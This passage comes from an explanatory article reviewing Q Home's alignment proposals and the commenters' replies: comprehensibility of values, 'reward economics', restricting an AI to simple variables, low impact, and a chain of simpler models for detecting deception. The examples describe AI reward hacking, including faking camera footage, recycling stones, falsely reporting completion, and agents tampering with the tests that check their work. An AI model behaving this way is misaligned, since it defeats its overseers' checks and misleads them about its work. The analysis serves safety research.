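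TsviBT answered that Q Home was describing only how people carry out their values over short periods. Q Home thought this use of the word "value" was too demanding, but added that limits on comprehension would still apply to an important extent to what people would want after much more reflection.

David Manheim raised a different problem. For millennia people chose foods they liked and improved their cooking without understanding the chemistry of food or the brain well enough to optimize taste directly. Q Home agreed that some judgements depend on "inscrutable brain machinery", but said that something counts as easy to comprehend if it usually behaves simply, even if nobody knows why. People can care about how food tastes, or about it continuing to taste the same, without knowing any chemistry. They would need chemistry only to care about which chemicals produce which tastes.

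Manheim disagreed, arguing that people learn about the foods they taste, but their guesses about other foods become less reliable the more those foods differ from anything they have tried. He also said that people don't comprehend the machinery behind their judgements, but use it to evaluate what is in front of them and make up explanations afterwards. Q Home replied that the machinery can count as part of a person's ability to comprehend, just as a device that reliably solved certain problems could count as part of its owner's problem-solving ability.

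But if a person comprehends whatever their brain can evaluate, then a few properties such as slow, smooth movement no longer measure comprehension, because no such property separates a good song from a bad one. Q Home acknowledges this contradiction in an appendix but doesn't think it defeats the argument. People remember exact experiences poorly, enjoy very different ones and have little control over them, so Q Home infers that respecting their values can't require much knowledge of the underlying machinery. Limited knowledge may be enough to avoid harming people, but that doesn't restore the claim that simple properties identify what people value.

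TristanTrim, another commenter, asked about people who want to change. TristanTrim was dissatisfied with their own current mental abilities and wanted to improve them, which would make more intricate preferences possible. Enough repeated improvements might lead to preferences of any complexity. TristanTrim compared this with the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly detailed shape produced by a very short equation, since a desire that is simple to state might also lead to very exacting demands.

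Q Home accepted that the principle may not hold for future humans and said it only has to hold for the values people have now. This reply is reasonable because someone can want to become a mathematician without yet wanting to prove any particular theorem. TristanTrim, however, suspected that wanting to have certain preferences later amounts to having them already. That seems too strong, but a present desire for growth does depend on how the growth turns out, which the person can't yet understand.

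### Is the principle true by definition?

Q Home told Manheim that the link between comprehension and value "logically can't be false", because people can't form preferences about things they can't consider. Manheim said that by values he meant what people actually pursue. Q Home answered that the complexity of human thought must limit these values too, since human thought produces them, and asked whether that wasn't "trivially true".

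It is, but only because it rules out so little. A religious person may want God's will to be done while believing that no human can comprehend God's will. By Q Home's distinction, this person values the comprehensible property of being what God wants. Any desire that someone can put into words would pass in the same way, however complicated its object.

If the principle requires the valued thing itself to behave simply, it excludes much more, but then it has counterexamples. Suppose a woman's closest friend secretly despises her and pretends so well that she never finds out. In normal circumstances, this friend behaves exactly as a sincere one would. Most people would still much prefer the sincere friend, and the difference between the two lies in the workings of the friend's mind, which are neither slow and smooth nor few in parts. The property "really likes me" is easy to understand, but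 whether a friend has it depends on those complicated workings.

A more modest claim is that people rarely want a specific, complicated state of affairs for its own sake. A lottery player wants the draw to produce particular numbers, but only because of the prize, and hardly anyone has a favourite arrangement of the photons in a room. This generalization is plausible, but evidence could overturn it. Q Home's proposal for AI needs more than the trivial version of the claim, because the proposal relies on simple behaviour to pick out the variables that matter to people.

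## Could an AI be kept from gaming its objective by limiting it to what people understand?

Q Home has made two proposals for stopping an AI from gaming its objective without first teaching it everything people value. The 2022 proposal would have the AI reject any solution that makes its own reward meaningless. The 2025 proposal would limit the AI to methods people could understand.

### Rewards as a kind of money

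In *Can "Reward Economics" solve AI Alignment?*, Q Home suggests modelling human values and the objects in the world as a "money system", a system of meaningful trades. Money has value only while other people will accept it, so someone who killed everyone to get more of it would gain nothing. Q Home wants an AI to think of its rewards the same way. If people asked it for paperclips with the value that paperclips have for humans, it could not kill everyone to make them, because paperclips can't be worth more than humanity.

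Q Home had first tried the idea on an AI told to make paperclips that cost one cent in the human economy. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern replied that such an AI could destroy the market, since the last recorded price would stay fixed if nobody traded again. Q Home then required an active market, and Gwern answered that the AI could create software agents that traded with one another at a constant price. Q Home fell back on a more general rule, that an AI should recognize full control over its own reward system as a hack that nobody could have been asking for.

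Q Home applies this thinking to well-known examples of AIs gaming their tasks. An AI rewarded for building houses might keep demolishing and rebuilding the same one. A cleaning robot might put a bucket over its head so that it sees no mess. Q Home points out that the builder could work forever without ever producing more than one usable house, and that the robot could change the value of a room just by putting the bucket on. Few economies work like this, so an AI might suspect that it had misunderstood the task even if it knew little about human values.

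One commenter objected that builders in crowded cities often demolish old buildings to put up new ones, and an AI could mistake this for a pathological system. Q Home replied that different tasks assume different systems, and that turning a worse thing into a better one is usually better than breaking and fixing something without improving it. This is sensible, but an AI following this advice has to know which building people would consider better, so it needs some knowledge of their values.

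The same commenter noticed a weakness in the comparison with money. People who depend on a market have a reason to treat others well, but someone who could do every job better than everyone else could leave. A very capable AI might be in that position. Q Home answered that "money systems" was only a metaphor.

### From coins to human values

Q Home hopes that an AI could learn how rewards go wrong in simple systems and apply the lessons to human values. In one example, an AI in a video game has to collect 100 points from five coins that reappear after a while. It finds a glitch that makes one coin reappear very fast, and is punished for using it. The AI concludes that its mistake was to take all its reward from one coin. When it later finds a way to change what coins are worth, it does not make one coin worth 100 points, because that would probably be the same mistake.

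Another commenter asked how this differed from ordinary value learning, in which an AI works out what people want from their feedback. As the commenter understood it, the AI has many hypotheses about what is good, people punish it for some glitches, and it learns to avoid whatever seems glitch-like. Q Home replied that a rule against glitch-like behaviour could not be translated into human ethics and might "age like milk" as the AI became smarter and its idea of a glitch changed. Q Home wanted the AI to learn more durable statements, such as that destroying the reason for a task is often meaningless.

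Such statements would be useful, but Q Home did not explain how an AI would learn them instead of the cruder rule. Q Home accepted that human feedback would still have to connect them with human values, so the proposal looks more like a kind of value learning than an alternative to it. The commenter also complained that Q Home had never defined a "money system", and compared the proposal to an offer of a quick way to make a billion dollars, where the benefits are obvious and the urgent question is how to get them. Q Home thought the idea was specific enough without a definition, but admitted in the post that it had no formal model.

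Ten days later, on 17 September 2022, Q Home published *Should AI learn human values, human norms or something else?*, which argues that there should be something better than value learning.

### Keeping to simple means

*A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?* offers a more definite test of what an AI may do, based on the comprehensibility ordering. Q Home's intuition is that an agent can get somewhat better at a task by recombining familiar kinds of action, but to get much better it must take more complicated actions and consider things that are harder to understand. If people could rank an AI's internal variables in this ordering, they could measure how much optimization it was doing.

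Q Home also makes the stronger claim that an agent that exploits only fairly simple variables can't game its outer objective unless something starts to exploit more complicated ones, which the agent can notice or stop. This assumes that someone chose the objective "with minimal competence" and that the agent's environment is fairly stable.

In the main example, a superintelligent robot must put stones in a pile while a couple of cameras record it. The outer objective is for the cameras to record it collecting stones, and the intent is for it to actually collect them. The robot can get its reward by walking around and picking up stones, which involves only simple variables. It could also hack the cameras and feed them fake video, but that would require manipulating much more complicated variables. A robot restricted to simple variables would therefore have to collect real stones.

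Somebody else could still hack the cameras or, less probably, a change in the environment could have the same effect. Q Home argues that the robot could detect this because collecting real stones would suddenly become useless for earning reward, and that it could then report the problem or stop it. The robot might sometimes legitimately need complicated methods, such as hacking an enemy's cameras to steal the enemy's stones. People could permit those methods in that one place, and the robot would make sure they did not spread elsewhere.

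But the robot could cheat by simple means. It could take stones off the back of the pile, where the cameras can't see, and add them again at the front. It could stand a large photograph of a pile in front of the lens, or falsely tell its owner it had finished. These tricks involve only slow, solid objects or plain words, and a child could understand them. The Soviet factory that made tiny shoes didn't need complicated methods either. Q Home could answer that a minimally competent objective would rule out such tricks. But then whoever writes the objective has to foresee them, and the restriction to simple variables protects only against more complicated ones.

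The robot's alarm might also miss a hack that made the cameras count every stone twice, because real stones would still earn reward. The restriction doesn't remove Goodhart's curse either, which applies just as much when choosing among equally simple plans.

Q Home's other example is speedrunning, in which players try to finish a video game as fast as possible. Suppose the time is a proxy for how well someone plays. Players can improve it by exploiting glitches, such as one that lets a character teleport. Q Home expects at least one of three signs to give a glitch away:

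- The game stops behaving normally, for instance because the character moves abnormally fast.
- The player does something that looks pointless to anyone with a simple model of the game, like hitting a wall several times.
- Small changes in what the player does have effects that a simple model can't explain, because a particular sequence of innocent actions triggers the glitch.

Q Home says that players who stick to simple variables can't cheat but can still play at an expert level. This example is more convincing than the robot because a game's designers intended a fairly small set of rules and most glitches visibly break them, but most real tasks have no such rules.

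### Painting cars pink

Q Home told David Manheim, who had questioned the principle, that the proposal does not require an AI to learn human values in detail. The AI would identify a broad set of things that includes what people value and leave everything in it alone, perhaps without knowing exactly which things those are. This connects the proposal with research on low impact, or how to make AIs complete tasks without large side effects.

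An AI that tried to minimize every effect of its actions could behave very strangely. Q Home's 2025 essay quotes a passage in which an AI asked to paint all cars pink might obscure people's vision so that they don't notice the change. An AI that cured cancer might kill enough people to keep the death rate unchanged. People want some of a task's consequences, so the AI needs a way to tell which ones.

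Q Home proposes allowing effects that simple variables can explain and treating all others as undesirable by default. For example, the AI may paint a car pink, but may not arrange water droplets in the air to make it look pink. The car may affect people's minds because they see that it is pink, but not through a strange subliminal influence. The AI may also try to use few drops of paint, but should not try to minimize its effect on individual atoms.

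Limiting an AI to what people understand deals well with bizarre side effects, but many terrible ones are easy to understand. An AI could flood a town to get water for washing the cars, and everyone would understand what had happened. Q Home says elsewhere that people should in any case control how many resources an AI uses, which would help here. The ordering measures how strange an effect is, not how bad it is, so preventing harms like this would depend largely on that resource limit.

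### A chain of simpler models

To tell whether a complicated AI is honest, Q Home also proposes building a series of models, each slightly more complicated than the last. People would check the simplest models themselves, and an automatic procedure would ensure that no model could deceive its simpler neighbour. Q Home compares this to cloning Einstein, simplifying the clone's brain a little, and repeating this until the clone is a village idiot. People would discard any clone that believed in nonexistent things, or in things that would take its cleverer neighbour too much effort to check. The simpler neighbour would not need to understand everything, just as a patient who knows no medicine can understand a doctor who admits to not having considered whether an operation is necessary. Einstein would then be unable to deceive the village idiot. Q Home acknowledges that this works only if translating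 brains into models built from the ordered variables takes little effort, Einstein's thinking needs nothing beyond the most complicated of those variables, and finding acceptable clones doesn't take too long. Each link would also have to be very secure, because if each independently had a 99% chance of holding, a chain of 100 links would hold only about 37% of the time.

### Who decides what is simple?

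Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, wrote *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of LessWrong posts on limiting Goodhart effects when people have no single set of true values to compare a proxy with. Steiner found Q Home's later essay interesting but thought it relied on people and AIs sharing a single scale of complexity. How simple something is depends on the language used to describe it. For example, a tune may take a page to describe in words but one line in musical notation. An AI might therefore do something that is simple in its own internal language but very complicated for people.

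Q Home replied that there are many scales, but people and AIs share all of them, so the designers can choose any. They would start with properties that are definitely easy for people to understand and gradually allow harder ones. Q Home expects this to cover everything important to human values long before the variables become too hard for the best mathematicians and physicists. Starting from human abilities removes some of the freedom that worried Steiner. But the designers would still have to translate the AI's concepts into the human scale, and a mistake there would let through the kind of action he described.

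Steiner also objected that the pink paint seems simple because people can buy it in a shop, but making it takes a sophisticated industry. An AI that started with no technology would probably learn to manipulate people before it could recreate a paint company's supply chain. If the ordering instead counted whatever is available as easy, the AI would switch from paint to holograms or manipulation once those became readily available.

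Q Home answered that how hard a technology is to understand is separate from how many resources it needs. If a technology is easier to understand than manipulating people but needs more resources, people can let the AI use those resources. If it is equally hard to understand, they should either forbid it or have the AI keep the complicated processes almost perfectly separate from people. A paint factory could perhaps meet that condition, since the chemistry stays inside and only the paint comes out. Medicine is harder to keep separate, because a new cancer drug works by making complicated changes inside a person's body. Someone would have to approve each such case using knowledge of what people value, which the ordering does not supply.

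Steiner also warned that an informal measure makes it easy to reach hopeful conclusions about what counts as simple. Q Home said the idea includes an explanation of why it can't fail, or why its flaws should be easy to predict and fix, but agreed that it was too early to accept this explanation.

### Which concepts is the AI using?

TsviBT, who had also rejected the principle about human values, doubted that anyone could tell which concepts an AI was using to optimize. One difficulty is what TsviBT calls the conceptual Doppelgänger problem, in which an AI forbidden to use a concept might have another that serves the same purpose in a form its overseers don't recognize. TsviBT thought this would be even harder to prevent if the overseers couldn't use the forbidden concepts themselves.

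Q Home replied that the AI, unlike an ordinary trained neural network, would form its concepts in a special language that lets people measure their complexity. No concept below a certain complexity would let it complete a task in a "weird" way. This would make hidden concepts easier to find, but long combinations of simple parts can still do complicated things. A beginner at chess can understand each of a grandmaster's next ten moves without seeing what they are for. Q Home's measure would therefore have to cover whole plans as well as the concepts in them.

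TsviBT then asked how a simple AI could judge the plans of a more complex one that knew things humans didn't. TsviBT said that making this work while keeping the AI useful was "almost just a restatement of the whole alignment problem." Q Home agreed that defining a language for a safe and useful AI more or less restates the problem, but said the essay also describes the language's main principle.

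Q Home illustrated this with the task of protecting a diamond. A simple AI represents the diamond as a basic object, while a more complex one represents only clouds of atoms. An automatic search finds the cloud that corresponds to the diamond, so the simple AI can learn which of the complex AI's plans would preserve it. Q Home admitted that the search step alone restates a known problem, finding the same object in two different models of the world. The ordering is supposed to solve this problem, but Q Home has not shown that it does. Q Home added that checking whether a plan's stranger steps are necessary would probably be hard too, and might need another new idea.

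### How would anyone measure it?

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, another alignment researcher, suggested that Q Home was looking for the Kolmogorov structure function. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of data, written K, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The structure function shows how closely programs of limited length can describe the string x:

h(k) = min { log₂|S| : x is in S, and K(S) ≤ k }

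Here S is a finite set of strings that includes x, |S| is the number of strings in it, and k is the maximum program length. For example, suppose x has 1,000 bits, with a zero in every second place and random bits elsewhere. A very short program can describe the set of all 1,000-bit strings, which gives a value of 1,000. A slightly longer one can specify the zeros, which lowers the value to 500. After that, each extra bit of program can do little more than record one random bit. The function separates the pattern in the data from the noise, much as Q Home wants simple models to capture what matters and leave out the rest.

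Q Home thought that the structure function might help measure complexity but would not find the same object in two models. Suppose the data is a long video of dogs. One program might generate a set of similar videos by simulating atoms, and the dogs in it would be stable clouds of atoms. The structure function depends on the program's length and the number of videos it generates, not on how it works inside, so it can't pick out the clouds that are dogs.

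Q Home's alternative is to allow only programs whose internal structure resembles simple patterns in what the senses detect. If one program describes dog-shaped patches on a screen, another with a very similar structure should describe the physical dogs that cause them. Gietelink Oldenziel thought a broader theory containing the structure function could also connect models. He recommended papers on measuring similarity but had no time to answer in detail. Q Home's objection to the function is sound, but the alternative still lacks a definition of "similar structure".

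### Power and practicality

The commenter plex called the idea "actually pretty cool" and ranked it near the top of the research they had read by people new to them, but expected the restriction to limit an AI's power a lot. Q Home accepts a limit of this kind. The most complicated model in the chain would have at least human-level intelligence and could know things that people don't, but it could not be arbitrarily smarter than people. That might be enough for many tasks, but the limit would be a serious handicap if a competitor built an AI without the restriction.

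Q Home acknowledges other limits. The idea is still informal, and proving that it works would first require formalizing it completely. Q Home intends the procedures only to be conceptually simple and finite, not practical. They are also meant for a task-directed AGI, which people could instruct to protect them from being killed, brainwashed or disempowered. TristanTrim worried that even an obedient AI of this kind might let people make stupid wishes that harm them.

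Q Home also doesn't know how to apply the idea directly to neural networks, which today's AI agents run on. These agents still game their tasks, for example by tampering with the tests meant to check their work.
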